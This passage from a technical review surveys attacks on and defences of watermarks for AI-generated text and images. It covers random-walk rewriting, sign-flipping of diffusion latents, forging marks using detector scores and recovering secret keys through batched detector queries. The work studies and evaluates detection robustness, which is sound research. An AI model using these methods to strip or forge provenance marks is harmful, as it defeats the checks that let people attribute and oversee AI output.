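| KGW | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.088 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.081 |
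| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.068 |

The verdicts cover only texts on which the attack succeeded, so they don't show how often it failed. The attackers could also stop a walk as soon as the detector's score fell below 1.645, which is help the theorem doesn't require. If an attacker knows nothing about the watermark's detector, Zhang and colleagues suggest stopping once 70% of the words in a 500-word text have changed.

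In one example, a story about an American football player, the watermark score fell from 7.34 to 2.78 after 15 accepted changes, and GPT-4 rated the new version as good as the original. But the player now drove from Iowa instead of taking the bus, and the quotation "I'm not a benchwarmer" had become "I always stand out". Such changes won't matter to a student who needs a passable essay, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the facts in a text will stay the same for those who need them to.

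They also attacked two image watermarks by repeatedly redrawing random squares that covered 2% of the picture. After 100 accepted changes, the average detection result for each watermark was no longer significant at the 5% level. They call these results preliminary because the model that redrew the squares was not much weaker than the watermarked model.

### The reply from Sandcastles

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions with newer models and human reviewers. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 270 marked stories, essays and news articles, using KGW and two watermarks, SIR and Adaptive, that take the meaning of the preceding text into account. The study used seven editors, ranging from one that replaced single words to one that rewrote the whole document.

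To test mixing, researchers took two responses to the same prompt, ran the random walk on one, and asked a language model which response the edited text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. They sampled about ten versions along each walk and asked about each one twice, swapping the order of the two originals. A model passed a test only if all its answers were correct. Llama-3.1-70B failed 53 of 4,555 tests. GPT-4o passed all but four of those 53, and o3-mini-high passed the remaining four. In a harder version, the editor rewrote sentences for 500 steps, and the prompts were so detailed that the two originals were very similar. Llama failed 13 of these 54 tests, but o3-mini-high again passed every test that the other two models had failed.

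To test the judges, people compared 795 edited texts with their originals and found 45% of the edited texts at least as good. The best automatic judge, a version of GPT-4o with extra training on such comparisons, scored 77.4 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. It was too expensive for long attacks, so the attacks used a cheaper judge that scored 69.8.

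The walks removed the watermark in 26% of cases on average. Human reviewers judged only 40% of a sample of these successes to be as good as the original, which reduced the average success rate to about 10%.

### Losing the mark but keeping the story

The origin test shows that the walks didn't mix within the steps allowed, but not that the watermarks survived. In the example with 300 slots, an average of 71 original words are still in place when the score reaches 1.645. Given two possible originals with the same key, counting matching words would pick the right one more than 99% of the time.

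Real texts reveal much more about their origin than that. After 108 sentence rewrites, GPT-4o could no longer tell which of two originals an essay about space exploration came from. Yet the essay still mentioned NASA's plan to return to the Moon by 2024 and the helium-3 that astronauts might find there, details that appeared in only one of the originals. Harel-Canada and colleagues remark that a person would have found this case trivial. A watermark in the choice of words doesn't depend on such details, so a text can keep them all and still pass as unmarked.

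The removal results confirm this. Rewriting sentences removed one of the three watermarks from 75% of texts, but the origin of the rewritten texts remained identifiable in every test.

Removal rates are therefore better evidence against the attack than the origin test, but the average of 10% understates what an attacker could do because it covers 21 combinations of watermark and editor, including several that almost never worked. An attacker would choose a better editor, so the next table gives the most successful one for each watermark. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which results belong to KGW and which to SIR, so those two labels may be swapped.

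| Watermark | Best editor | Mark removed | As good as the original, on review | Success after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Rewrites the whole document | 45% | 8 of 20 | 18% |
| KGW, as labelled | Replaces six words at a time | 32% | 14 of 20 | 23% |
| SIR, as labelled | Rewrites one sentence at a time | 75% | 13 of 20 | 49% |

The last column is a rough estimate because each row has only 20 reviewed texts. Still, an attack that works about half the time, even with a judge that often makes mistakes, is a serious problem for a watermark meant to be strong. The reply is more convincing for the other two watermarks.

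Harel-Canada and colleagues argue that the judge's errors add up over a long walk. This is partly right, because damage of a kind that the judge can't recognise will build up. But the judge compares the whole current text with the original at each step, so it can still catch other damage that it missed earlier.

They also doubt that the graph is connected. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* by small edits would produce muddled mixtures of the two along the way, which a strict judge would reject. Good responses may therefore form separate groups, with no path of small edits between them. This matters little if the watermark is in the word choice, because each story can be reworded in a huge number of ways, few of which would match the key. If the key determined the plot, however, rewording would not remove the watermark. An attacker would need an editor that can make larger changes,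 such as changing a sentence and then revising the rest of the text to fit.

### Better judges and editors

The models in these tests date from early 2025 or before. Edelman and colleagues predicted that progress would favour the attacker, because stronger models make better judges and editors but don't make a watermark easier to embed. Harel-Canada and colleagues are less sure that judges will improve enough. They suggest that checking may be harder than writing for language models, which are trained mostly on finished texts and rarely on drafts with an editor's criticisms. But they accept that cheap reasoning models could become accurate enough to sustain the attack.

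A more recent comparison by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *MarkSec* includes the random walk, but it doesn't settle the question because open models from 2024 wrote the marked texts and an automatic judge scored the results. The walk removed most of the marks it was tested on, but only about a third of all texts both lost the mark and passed the quality check. A single rewording of the whole text by a language model did about twice as well. No published test seems to have used the frontier models of late 2026 as judge or editor.

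Because simple rewording works, the random walk is less important as a practical attack. It is valuable mainly because its proof covers every kind of watermark, including those in a text's meaning, which rewording would not remove.

### The hash thought experiment

Zhang and colleagues offer another reason to expect that progress will help attackers. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random, here one between 1 and 2²⁵⁶. Suppose a prompt has N good responses. The attacker asks for a good response whose hash is below 2²⁵⁶/N. Each response meets this condition with probability 1/N, so on average one does. When only one does, a model that answers correctly has no choice of responses in which to hide a watermark. The attacker can find N by binary search, and can change the hash function if no response qualifies.

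In November 2023, language models couldn't evaluate even simple hash functions, as Zhang and colleagues noted. A model that can run code now does so easily, but only to check a response it has already written. Finding the right one by trial takes about N attempts. The text with 300 slots has 2³⁰⁰ versions, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Even a paragraph with 40 slots has about a trillion, and trying them all would take 13 days at a million attempts a second. The binary search has a similar problem, because an attacker whose search fails can't tell whether no response qualifies or the model didn't find one.

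The single response that meets the condition is even harder to find by sampling from the marked model. If marked responses are a small share of all the good ones, that response is probably unmarked, and the marked model may almost never write it. A looser condition, which one response in a thousand meets, takes only about a thousand attempts to satisfy. But the hash is unrelated to the key, so the response that passes will be marked like the model's other responses.

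The experiment therefore needs a model that can construct the right response directly. For a cryptographic hash function, no known method does much better than trial and error, but a simpler function might make direct construction possible. In the example with 300 slots, the attacker could use any public rule to label one of the two words in each slot, then replace the hash with 300 random conditions, each requiring an even or odd number of labelled words in some set of slots. A computer can solve such a system in a fraction of a second. But an attacker who has a list of the interchangeable words for every slot could remove the mark by flipping a coin to choose each word.

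## Pseudorandom codes and guarantees against a bounded number of edits

The random walk succeeds because nothing limits how much of the text it changes. If an attacker may change only a fixed share, cryptographers can prove that a mark survives without causing any loss of quality that an efficient test could detect. The proofs use pseudorandom codes, which Christ and Gunn introduced in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). The codewords look random without the key, but someone with the key can recognise them even after many errors.

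### The weakness of earlier undetectable marks

In 2023, Christ, Gunn and Zamir defined undetectability for text watermarks and built a scheme that satisfies it no matter how many marked replies users collect. But the detector needs long, unedited stretches of the original text.

Christ and Gunn use a simplified version that works on bits to explain the problem. The first ℓ bits are random, and a pseudorandom function with a secret key computes each later bit from the ℓ bits before it. The detector repeats these calculations and counts how often the results match the text. Unrelated text matches about half the time.

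Suppose ℓ is 40 and an attacker flips a random 20% of the bits. Only about one in 7,500 runs of 40 bits then stays intact, and the match rate falls to 50.004%. With ℓ = 5, a third of the runs stay intact and the match rate is about 60%, which is easy to detect in a long text. But the same run always leads to the same next bit, and runs start to repeat after roughly 2^(ℓ/2) replies, which is a million for ℓ = 40 but only six for ℓ = 5. The owner therefore has to choose between surviving edits and staying undetectable.

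Attackers can also defeat such schemes without changing any words. In the "emoji attack", they ask the model to put an emoji between every two words, then delete the emojis, which breaks every run of the original output. Christ and Gunn say that owners can adapt the schemes to evenly spaced emojis, but they know of no fix if the model inserts the emojis at random.

### Secret parity checks

A pseudorandom code spreads its pattern over the whole string. The secret key is a list of parity checks. Each check covers t positions in a string of n bits, such as positions 4, 17 and 92, and holds if an even number of those bits are 1. A separate encoding key, which the owner can publish, turns a short random seed into a string that satisfies every check. The encoder then flips a small share of the bits at random. Finally, it applies a pad by flipping the bits at a fixed, randomly chosen set of positions.

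The detector removes the pad and counts how many checks hold. Without the pad, it would always flag the all-zeros string, which satisfies every check.

Errors weaken the pattern gradually. Suppose each bit flips independently with probability p. A check still holds if an even number of its t bits have flipped. To find the chance of this, give each bit the value −1 if it flipped and +1 if it didn't. The product of the t values is +1 exactly when the check holds. Each value averages 1 − 2p, so the product averages (1 − 2p)ᵗ, and the check holds with probability

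(1 + (1 − 2p)ᵗ)/2.

For t = 3 and p = 0.1, this is 0.756, compared with 0.5 for unrelated text. (Christ and Gunn's overview has a minus sign in this formula, which gives the chance that the check fails.)

A single check is weak evidence, but a string of 131,072 bits can have about 130,000 checks. In unrelated text, 50% of the checks hold on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. Christ and Gunn's detector reports a mark if the share of checks that hold exceeds ½ + r^(−1/4), where r is the number of checks. Here the threshold is 55.3%, 38 standard deviations above chance.

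The table shows how the share falls as errors increase. The last column gives the largest t at which this detector still works on a string of that length. That column uses a formula that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) corrected in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*.

| Share of bits flipped | 3-bit checks that hold | 7-bit checks that hold | Largest usable t |
|---|---|---|---|
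| 5% | 86.5% | 73.9% | 21 |
| 10% | 75.6% | 60.5% | 10 |
| 20% | 60.8% | 51.4% | 4 |
| 30% | 53.2% | 50.1% | 2 |

Small checks survive edits best but are also the easiest to discover. An attacker with many codewords could try every set of t positions, where t is the number of bits in a check, and look for one whose parity is unusually regular. A string of 16,384 bits has only about 7 × 10¹¹ sets of three. An owner who accepts a threshold of five standard deviations can use checks of up to 8 bits at 20% errors, but larger checks still tolerate fewer edits.

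Longer strings solve this problem in theory. Christ and Gunn let t grow in proportion to the logarithm of n, so trying every set takes more than polynomial time. They prove that, for any constant error rate below one half, a suitable code of this kind tolerates errors at that rate.

### Turning a codeword into text

To mark a text, the owner uses a codeword in place of the model's random numbers. Suppose the text is a string of bits and the model gives the next bit a 30% chance of being 1. The marked model writes 0 if the codeword's bit is 0, and writes 1 with 60% probability if the codeword's bit is 1. The two cases are equally likely, so the chance of a 1 is still 30%. When 1 is the more likely bit, the same rule applies with 0 and 1 swapped. Anyone who could tell marked text from ordinary text could therefore tell codewords from random strings.

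In this example, the text agrees with the codeword 80% of the time. The error rate always equals the distance between the model's probability and one half. It is zero when 0 and 1 are equally likely and rises to one half when the model is certain of the bit, which then carries no information about the codeword. The detector treats the text as a damaged codeword, so it doesn't need the prompt or the model.

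Edits add to this damage. If an attacker flips a random 10% of the bits in a text that already has 20% errors, the error rate rises to 26% rather than 30%, because some flips undo earlier errors. Three-bit checks then hold 55.5% of the time. Christ and Gunn prove that the mark survives any constant rate of random flips below one half, provided the text is long and unpredictable enough. If the model uses many short codewords one after another, the mark also survives cropping as long as the text for one full codeword remains.

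### What the secrecy depends on

The main assumption is that learning parity with noise (LPN), one of the noisy-equation problems behind Jain and colleagues' obfuscator, is hard. Each codeword bit records, with occasional errors, whether a chosen set of seed bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. If LPN is hard, nobody can efficiently distinguish these codeword bits from random bits, even if they know which seed bits are in each set.

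LPN concerns random selections, but the owner arranges them to satisfy the secret checks. Christ and Gunn offer two ways to show that this makes no noticeable difference. The first assumes that a problem called planted XOR is also hard, meaning that nobody can efficiently detect a hidden relation among a few positions. This assumption is less standard than LPN. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that a known theorem contradicted it at the settings Christ and Gunn first chose, so they changed the settings to avoid the resulting attack.

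The second way is to shorten the seed to about (log n)² bits. The selections are then almost perfectly random despite the hidden checks, so the proof doesn't need planted XOR. But a short seed is easier to find, so the proof must assume that LPN is hard even for attackers with much more than polynomial time. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) still cites this stronger assumption as the basis for pseudorandom codes.

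AI has recently become good at attacking cryptography. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. They did not name the affected schemes or mention LPN, and they are withholding their methods.

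The AI-assisted attacks published earlier in 2026 have other targets. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Anthropic later released four papers on lattices. According to Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one describes a theoretical attack by quantum computers and the other three support the security of lattice schemes. Smart's *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), which Smart prompted ChatGPT to write, comes closest to LPN. It describes an attack on a relative of LPN, but the attack depends on unproven results from other preprints and is not practical.

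No AI-found attack on LPN or planted XOR appears to be public. This is weaker evidence of safety than usual, because two leading labs are keeping some of their results secret.

A scheme can also fail even when its assumption holds. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to break eight published schemes, and every flaw was in how a scheme used its assumption. The known problems with pseudorandom codes are also in how the codes use their assumptions.

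### Attacks at realistic sizes

Christ and Gunn's theorems describe what happens as n grows, but a model's reply has a limited length. Wang and colleagues calculated how many operations attacks need at sizes that models can use. In one case, detecting the mark took about 2²², or four million, operations. The published method for generating keys also often produced weak keys, for which some positions always receive the same bit before errors are added. With checks of three or four bits, nearly every key for the text scheme was weak. Wang and colleagues propose a method that makes weak keys very rare.

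They also found a removal attack. The attacker first works out which bits of a codeword the encoder flipped, then flips only other bits, so that none of the new errors cancel the encoder's. For text codes of up to 131,072 bits, this takes at most about 2⁷⁵ operations, compared with the usual security target of 2¹²⁸. Reaching that target would require more than 16 million bits, but the longest replies Wang and colleagues considered, at 32,768 tokens, provide about one million.

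These attacks start from the encoding key, so an owner can block them in this form by keeping the key private. Doing so has little downside if only the owner runs the model.

A more basic problem with the text scheme is that ordinary text is too predictable. Wang and colleagues tested the scheme on 1,024-token replies from a DeepSeek model with seven billion weights, using a range of temperatures. Higher temperatures make a model's choices more random. At 1.0 and 1.2, the owner's detector could not find the mark. At 1.4 it found the mark in 60% of replies, but the text often switched between languages. At 1.6 and above, the text was almost unreadable.

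With three-bit checks, the detector in this test could tolerate errors in about 22% of bits. Even at a temperature of 1.8, the text disagreed with the codeword on 20% of bits before any editing, so an attacker would have needed to edit very little to evade detection.

### Deleted words and adaptive attackers

Deleting one word shifts every later bit, so the checks no longer line up with the text. To handle deletions, Christ and Gunn replace each codeword bit with a block of random bits whose majority is that bit. In a block of 10,001 random bits, the majority leads by about 80 on average. Random deletions shorten all the blocks by roughly the same amount. If the detector cuts the remaining text into equal blocks, each one mostly overlaps the corresponding original block, and its majority matches the codeword bit more often than not. This turns deletions into ordinary bit errors, which the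 code can handle.

The text must be long because each block must be much longer than the number of bits in the codeword. A codeword of 16,384 bits would therefore need far more than 268 million bits of text. The theorem also assumes that deletions occur at random and that the text rarely repeats words. Golowich and Moitra study a broader measure of damage in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks for Language Models*. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

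In *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues consider adaptive attackers, who can query the decoder and use its answers to decide which bits to change. According to Wang and colleagues, the proof of security relies on the hardness of LPN. Their removal attack also works against this stronger security definition when the code is short, because the attacker can ignore the decoder.

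### Codewords in images

Images suit pseudorandom codes better than text does because image generators use a lot of randomness that the owner can later recover. A diffusion model starts from a list of random Gaussian numbers, called a latent, and gradually turns it into a picture. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the latent has 16,384 numbers. Gunn, Zhao and Song use a codeword to set the sign of each number and leave its size random. If the codeword looks random, so does the latent, and the mark doesn't affect the quality of the picture.

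To find the mark, the owner runs the model approximately backwards to estimate the latent, then decodes its signs. Francati and colleagues report that about 90% of the estimated signs are correct for an unedited picture. The mark survives heavy compression, but they erased it with a much milder edit, cropping 15 pixels from each side of a 512 × 512 picture and enlarging the rest to the original size.

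| Edit | Signs that changed |
|---|---|
| Making every pixel slightly redder | Under 10% |
| Shrinking to 312 × 312 pixels, then enlarging | 12.1% |
| Cropping, then filling the border with black | 16.7% |
| JPEG compression at 15% quality | 32% |
| Cropping 15 pixels per side, then enlarging | About 50% |

The decoder failed in all of more than a thousand tests of the last edit. The picture looks the same but no longer lines up with the detector, as with the slight rotations in the BOWS contest.

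In one example, 48.07% of the 16,384 signs had changed. An owner who had stored that picture's codeword could still have recognised it, because this share is almost five standard deviations below the 50% expected by chance. But the scheme draws a new codeword for every picture, so the detector has to rely on the checks. At that error rate, only 50.003% of three-bit checks would hold, which is too close to 50% for the detector to notice.

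The table suggests a remedy, because cropping alone does modest damage if the rest of the picture stays in place. An owner could shrink a suspect picture by various amounts, add a border each time, and test every version. The extra attempts would raise the false positive rate, but a stricter threshold could compensate.

### The limit at one half

Francati and colleagues also proved that no code can guarantee detection after edits to slightly more than a 1 − 1/q share of its symbols, where q is the number of values each symbol can take. For bits, this limit is one half. Suppose an attacker replaces the codeword with a random string. Each new symbol matches the old one with probability 1/q, so the attacker has changed only about 1 − 1/q of the symbols. A detector guaranteed to accept anything with slightly more than that share of changes would have to accept the random string. But the random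 string is unrelated to the key, so the limit on false positives requires the detector to reject it.

For bits, the limit on the error rate is one half. The argument applies to any scheme, secret or public, regardless of the attacker's computing power. Allowing more false positives doesn't change the limit. A detector that wrongly flags half of all random strings will still miss about half of the codewords at this error rate.

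The limit is tight. Francati and colleagues describe a simple code that works at any constant error rate below it. The codeword is the key itself, and the detector accepts any string close enough to the key. Such a mark would be easy to notice because every codeword is the same. Christ and Gunn's codes reach the same limit for random bit flips and, if their assumptions hold, are also undetectable.

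The limit depends heavily on what counts as a symbol. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit would be 99.998% of tokens. Replacing that many tokens at random would destroy the text, so the theorem doesn't give an attacker a usable way to remove the watermark from an essay. The crop matters because it scrambles the signs without ruining the image.

### Why the two impossibility results fit with the codes

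Christ and Gunn's guarantee covers only a limited number of changes, and the random walk can exceed that number. Suppose a code could tolerate changes in 20% of the slots in the earlier example, a text with 300 slots and two equally good words for each. The walk would reach 20% after about 150 steps. In the long run, half the slots would differ from the original, which is the coding limit for two symbols.

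A watermark could withstand the walk if every good response were within the protected distance of the marked one, but the detector would then wrongly flag good responses that people wrote without the key. The watermark could withstand the walk without these false positives only if the key influenced which responses count as good. The random-walk theorem rules this out by assuming that the judge works without the key.

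The code's guarantee is most useful against damage that isn't aimed at the watermark, such as compression, cropping or a few changed words. It is much less useful against a language model that rewrites every sentence, because rewriting changes the wording and position of nearly all the text.

### Pushing a known mark across the boundary

An attacker who aims at the mark may need only a small change. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) describes a known-watermark attack that earlier researchers had developed against the image scheme. The attacker can't tell from a picture alone whether it carries a mark, but may already know, for instance because they made it with a marked generator. The attacker also knows that the detector uses the sign of each number in the latent, so the boundary for every number is zero.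 The numbers closest to zero need the smallest change to cross it.

If the latent's entries are Gaussian, flipping the signs of the 20% closest to zero requires moving the latent by about 6.5% of its length. Random noise of the same size would flip only about 2% of the signs, and it would have to be 11 times as large to flip 20%. Undetectability doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker doesn't need to distinguish the codeword from a random string.

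The attack may still fail to make a picture pass as ordinary. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) tested six removal methods, including this one and the random walk. For each method, they trained a detector to recognise the traces it leaves. With a false positive target of 1%, every detector caught at least 99% of the altered pictures. In another test, of five methods, only one of 750 pictures lost its mark, stayed close to the original and escaped the trace detector.

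This kind of detection requires examples of the removal method, and it shows only that someone processed a picture, not which model made it. Goonatilake and Ateniese also prove that, under idealised assumptions, an attacker could leave no trace. They treat cropping and resizing as ordinary edits that honest users make, so looking for traces would not expose the crop that defeated the image mark.

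The paper that introduced the known-watermark attack also proposes a defence, called boundary hiding. The owner multiplies the marked latent by a secret rotation matrix before generating the picture, and the detector reverses the rotation before reading the signs. Rotating a list of independent Gaussian numbers doesn't change its distribution, so the pictures are just as good. But each sign that the detector reads depends on all 16,384 numbers, and attackers can't tell which small changes would flip it. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the secret matrix has about 268 million entries.

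Lee and Chang report a theorem that efficient attackers with many marked pictures but no access to the detector can do only negligibly better than adding random noise of the same size. Like Christ and colleagues' guarantee for Gaussian marks in weights, the theorem relies on attackers not knowing which way to move. It doesn't guarantee that the mark survives large changes to the latent, such as those from cropping and enlarging a picture. It also depends on keeping the detector private. Lee and Chang show that attackers who can send the detector batches of queries can recover the secret rotation.

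## Public detectors and what they give an attacker

Boundary hiding protects an image mark only as long as attackers can't query the detector. But since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content so that others can detect it, and companies have begun to open their detectors. Journalists can use an open detector to check a text, but its answers can also help an attacker remove the mark or forge it by adding it to text the model didn't generate.

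### What Claude's text mark survives

According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), light editing probably leaves part of the mark in place, while a rewrite that replaces every word removes it. Only words that Claude chose can carry the mark, so a text that Claude only proofread may carry too little to detect. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, even if a person wrote the original. Code carries less of it than prose because a different term could break the program.

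Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists other ways to lose the mark, such as paraphrasing the text, translating it or mixing it with other writing. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may not mark its text reliably if a customer changes the temperature or either of two related settings, so some users can avoid the mark without editing anything. Anthropic gives no detection rates for these cases.

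The most popular removal tool, which had more than 14,000 stars on GitHub by August 19, rewrites the text but doesn't guarantee that the mark is gone (Stanciuc, *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*, 2026). Nobody could verify the claims of such tools without Anthropic's detector, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026).

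### Who can use a detector

The Act requires every provider to mark content, but signing the code of practice that spells out how to comply is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. About 190 organisations have signed, including Anthropic. The law firm Freshfields says signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens.

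Signatories to the code must offer a way to detect their marks. The law firm Slaughter and May says this must usually be free and open to relevant groups such as users and researchers, although smaller companies may charge if detection is expensive to run. The law firm PLMJ reports that the code makes an exception for free-form text, where it classes watermark detection as a less reliable mechanism with separate rules on access.

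Anthropic's text detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply to use it, as can businesses that have to check their own Claude outputs. Anthropic says these limits are consistent with the code, and it plans to widen access.

Detectors for other media are more open. OpenAI has a public tool for checking images and audio, and in July it added access for automated queries, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). In October, OpenAI extended its marking programme to text in the EU. Lee and Chang note that Google lets the public check content for its SynthID marks and has announced a service for automated queries. They also mention reverse-SynthID, an open-source imitation of Google's detector. If the imitation is accurate enough,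 attackers can query it instead, as often as they like, without Google noticing.

### What each kind of answer adds

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a text watermark detector helps attackers. It compared attackers who have no detector with attackers whose detector returns a yes or no, a p-value (the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high), or a score for each token.

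Gumbel-max, one of the watermarks tested, belongs to the same family as Claude's. The secret key and the few tokens before each position determine a random-looking number r between 0 and 1 for every candidate token. The sampler picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that candidate. Averaged over all keys, this selects each token with exactly its original probability.

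The detector recalculates r for each token in a text and adds up the values of −ln(1 − r). In unmarked text these values average 1 per token. Where a marked model chose between two equally likely tokens, they average 1.5, because the model picked the token with the larger r. A text with 400 such choices would score about 600, while 400 tokens of unmarked text would score about 400, with a standard deviation of 20.

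For the removal tests, the language model Qwen2.5-7B wrote 1,000 marked answers to everyday questions, averaging 360 tokens. The forgery tests started from 1,000 answers that people had written. The detector's false positive rate was one in a thousand. The attackers used two methods:

- Rephrasing: another language model rewrites the whole text. With yes-or-no answers, the attacker tries increasingly random rewrites and keeps the first that passes. With token scores, the attacker steers each word of the rewrite away from the mark, or towards it for a forgery.
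- Word edits: a smaller model replaces up to 10% of the words. Without scores, the attacker picks the words at random. With scores, the attacker replaces the words that contribute most to the mark, or least for a forgery.

The table gives the range of success rates across four marks, namely Gumbel-max and KGW (which the paper calls Maryland), each with one or two keys. All the keys were public in this test.

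| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no answers | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70–95% | 81–99% | 99.5–100% |
| Removal by word edits | 1.5–34% | 1.6–40% | 16–99% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0–0.4% | 0.3–1.1% | 6–79% |
| Forgery by word edits | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% | 1.3–56% |

Yes-or-no answers from a detector raised the success rate of rephrasing by only 4 to 11 percentage points, because rephrasing usually worked without them. The rewritten texts also stayed slightly closer to the originals, since the attacker could stop as soon as the mark was gone. An attacker with a detector can also check whether the attack worked before submitting the essay, and try another rewriting model if it didn't, a benefit the success rates don't measure. Developers of removal tools could use the detector to test their products.

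Token scores help an attacker much more than yes or no answers do. With one key, word edits removed the Gumbel-max mark from 72% of texts when the attacker had token scores, compared with 1.5% without them. Scores also make forgery possible, because they show which replacement words agree with the key. A yes or no answer gives a forger little guidance, since a human text starts far below the detection threshold and changing one word almost never changes the answer.

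A forger can still succeed by luck. If each rewrite of a text had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being falsely flagged as watermarked, a forger who submitted 1,000 rewrites would have a 63% chance of getting at least one flagged. A provider can make this unlikely by limiting queries or using a much stricter threshold, but a stricter threshold misses more watermarked texts that are short or heavily edited.

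The attackers who got only yes-or-no answers in these tests used them only to decide when to stop. The sensitivity attack on media marks shows that the same answers can reveal much more near the threshold. For example, a forger could add just enough genuine marked text to a false paragraph to bring the whole document close to the threshold. The forger could then change the paragraph one word at a time, keeping changes that turn a "no" into a "yes" and trimming the genuine text as the score rises. The low forgery rates in the table therefore don't show that yes-or-no answers are safe against an attacker who can make many queries.

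A p-value is almost as useful to an attacker as token scores, because the attacker can estimate a token's score by removing the token and seeing how the p-value changes. An earlier draft of the EU code, quoted by the news site PYMNTS, asked for detectors that let people verify content "with confidence scores". Attackers could use such scores in the same way.

### Publishing half of the key

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the provider uses two keys and publishes one. The model picks one of the keys with equal probability for each token. Anyone can test a text with the public key, while the provider tests it with both. The public test has only half the signal, so it missed 9.0% of unaltered marked texts, compared with 1.7% for the provider's test.

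An attacker who follows the public detector changes the public score more than the private one. In an unaltered text, marked or not, the difference between the two scores at each token should be positive as often as negative. The provider adds up these differences, then repeats the sum 50,000 times with randomly flipped signs. If fewer than one in a thousand of the random sums are as extreme as the real one, the provider concludes that someone has tampered with the text. An unusually low public score suggests that the attacker removed a watermark, and an unusually high one suggests that they forged it.

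A careful attacker can push the public score far enough past the threshold to fool the provider's main test, while trying to keep the imbalance too small for the tampering test to detect. The table compares the best results for attackers who did this using detailed scores from the public detector with those for attackers who had no detector. Word edits made to remove the watermark changed up to 20% of the words.

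| Attack | Fools the public detector | Passes both of the provider's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing, no detector | 92.3% | 80.7% |
| Removal by rephrasing, with scores | 100% | 98.7% |
| Removal by word edits, no detector | 62.5% | 25.6% |
| Removal by word edits, with scores | 99.8% | 30.7% |
| Forgery by rephrasing, with scores | 19.6% | 5.9% |
| Forgery by word edits, with scores | 99.9% | 44.7% |

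The split key limits how much attackers trying to remove the watermark gain over blind rephrasing, which already works most of the time. When attackers who edited words pushed the public score ten times further than in the table, the tampering test caught 99.4% of the texts that had fooled the main test.

The results for forgery are less reassuring. Milis and colleagues emphasise that the provider can identify most forgeries, but almost 45% of the best ones passed both tests. The forgeries passed the public detector nearly every time, so a newspaper that relied on it would attribute a forged text to Claude until the provider corrected the mistake. The public half is therefore useful for checking texts that nobody had a reason to fake, such as routine emails from an AI assistant, but much weaker as evidence in a dispute.

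These forgers needed detailed scores. A provider could withhold them by running the public test on its own servers and returning only a yes or no, perhaps with random answers near the threshold. But one purpose of publishing a key is to let other platforms build the test into their own software, and anyone with the key can calculate every token's public score.

Keeping both keys private doesn't rule out forgery either, because attackers can collect marked texts and work out which words the key makes more likely. In Milis and colleagues' tests, this method forged the mark in most texts when the mark depended on the two preceding tokens, but in at most 3% when it depended on three.

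The split also worked with a version of SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's mark, and showed a similar pattern. The rates for Claude itself could differ, because a model that is more certain of its next word leaves a weaker mark. The researchers had to raise the temperature of another model, Gemma-3-4B, to 1.5 before its mark was comparably strong.

### Recovering an image mark's secret in one batch

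For images, Lee and Chang study attackers who must choose all their queries in advance. Public services often limit the number of queries per account, but an attacker can divide a fixed list among many accounts. This is harder when each query depends on the answer to the previous one.

They define removal as a game played on the image generator's starting latents:

1. The attacker receives many marked and unmarked latents.
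2. The attacker sends the detector a batch of queries and receives a yes or no for each.
3. The attacker receives a new marked latent and may change it by a distance of at most ε.

The attacker wins if the detector no longer finds the mark. Enough random noise removes any such mark, so the definition compares the attacker with someone who only adds noise. A scheme is secure with factor c if no efficient attacker succeeds noticeably more often than random noise of size cε does.

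Boundary hiding fails this test because it rotates every latent with the same secret matrix. An attacker who learns the matrix can again find the numbers whose signs are easiest to flip. To learn it, the attacker adds different random noise to many copies of a marked latent, just strong enough to put them near the detector's limit. If the detector tolerates a share τ of flipped signs, the right standard deviation for the noise is tan(πτ), or about 0.32 when τ is 10%.

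The attacker keeps only the patterns that made the mark undetectable. These patterns tend to be larger than usual along the hidden axes, because movement along those axes flips signs. The attacker then uses independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals, to look for directions in which the patterns depart most from a bell curve. These directions approximate the rows of the secret matrix.

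Lee and Chang used 16,384² queries, or about 268 million, to attack latents the size of those in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which have 16,384 numbers. The attack took about 23 hours on five GPUs. The recovered axes had an average alignment of 0.87 to 0.99 with the true ones, depending on the detector's tolerance. Perfect alignment is 1, and a random guess would score about 0.008.

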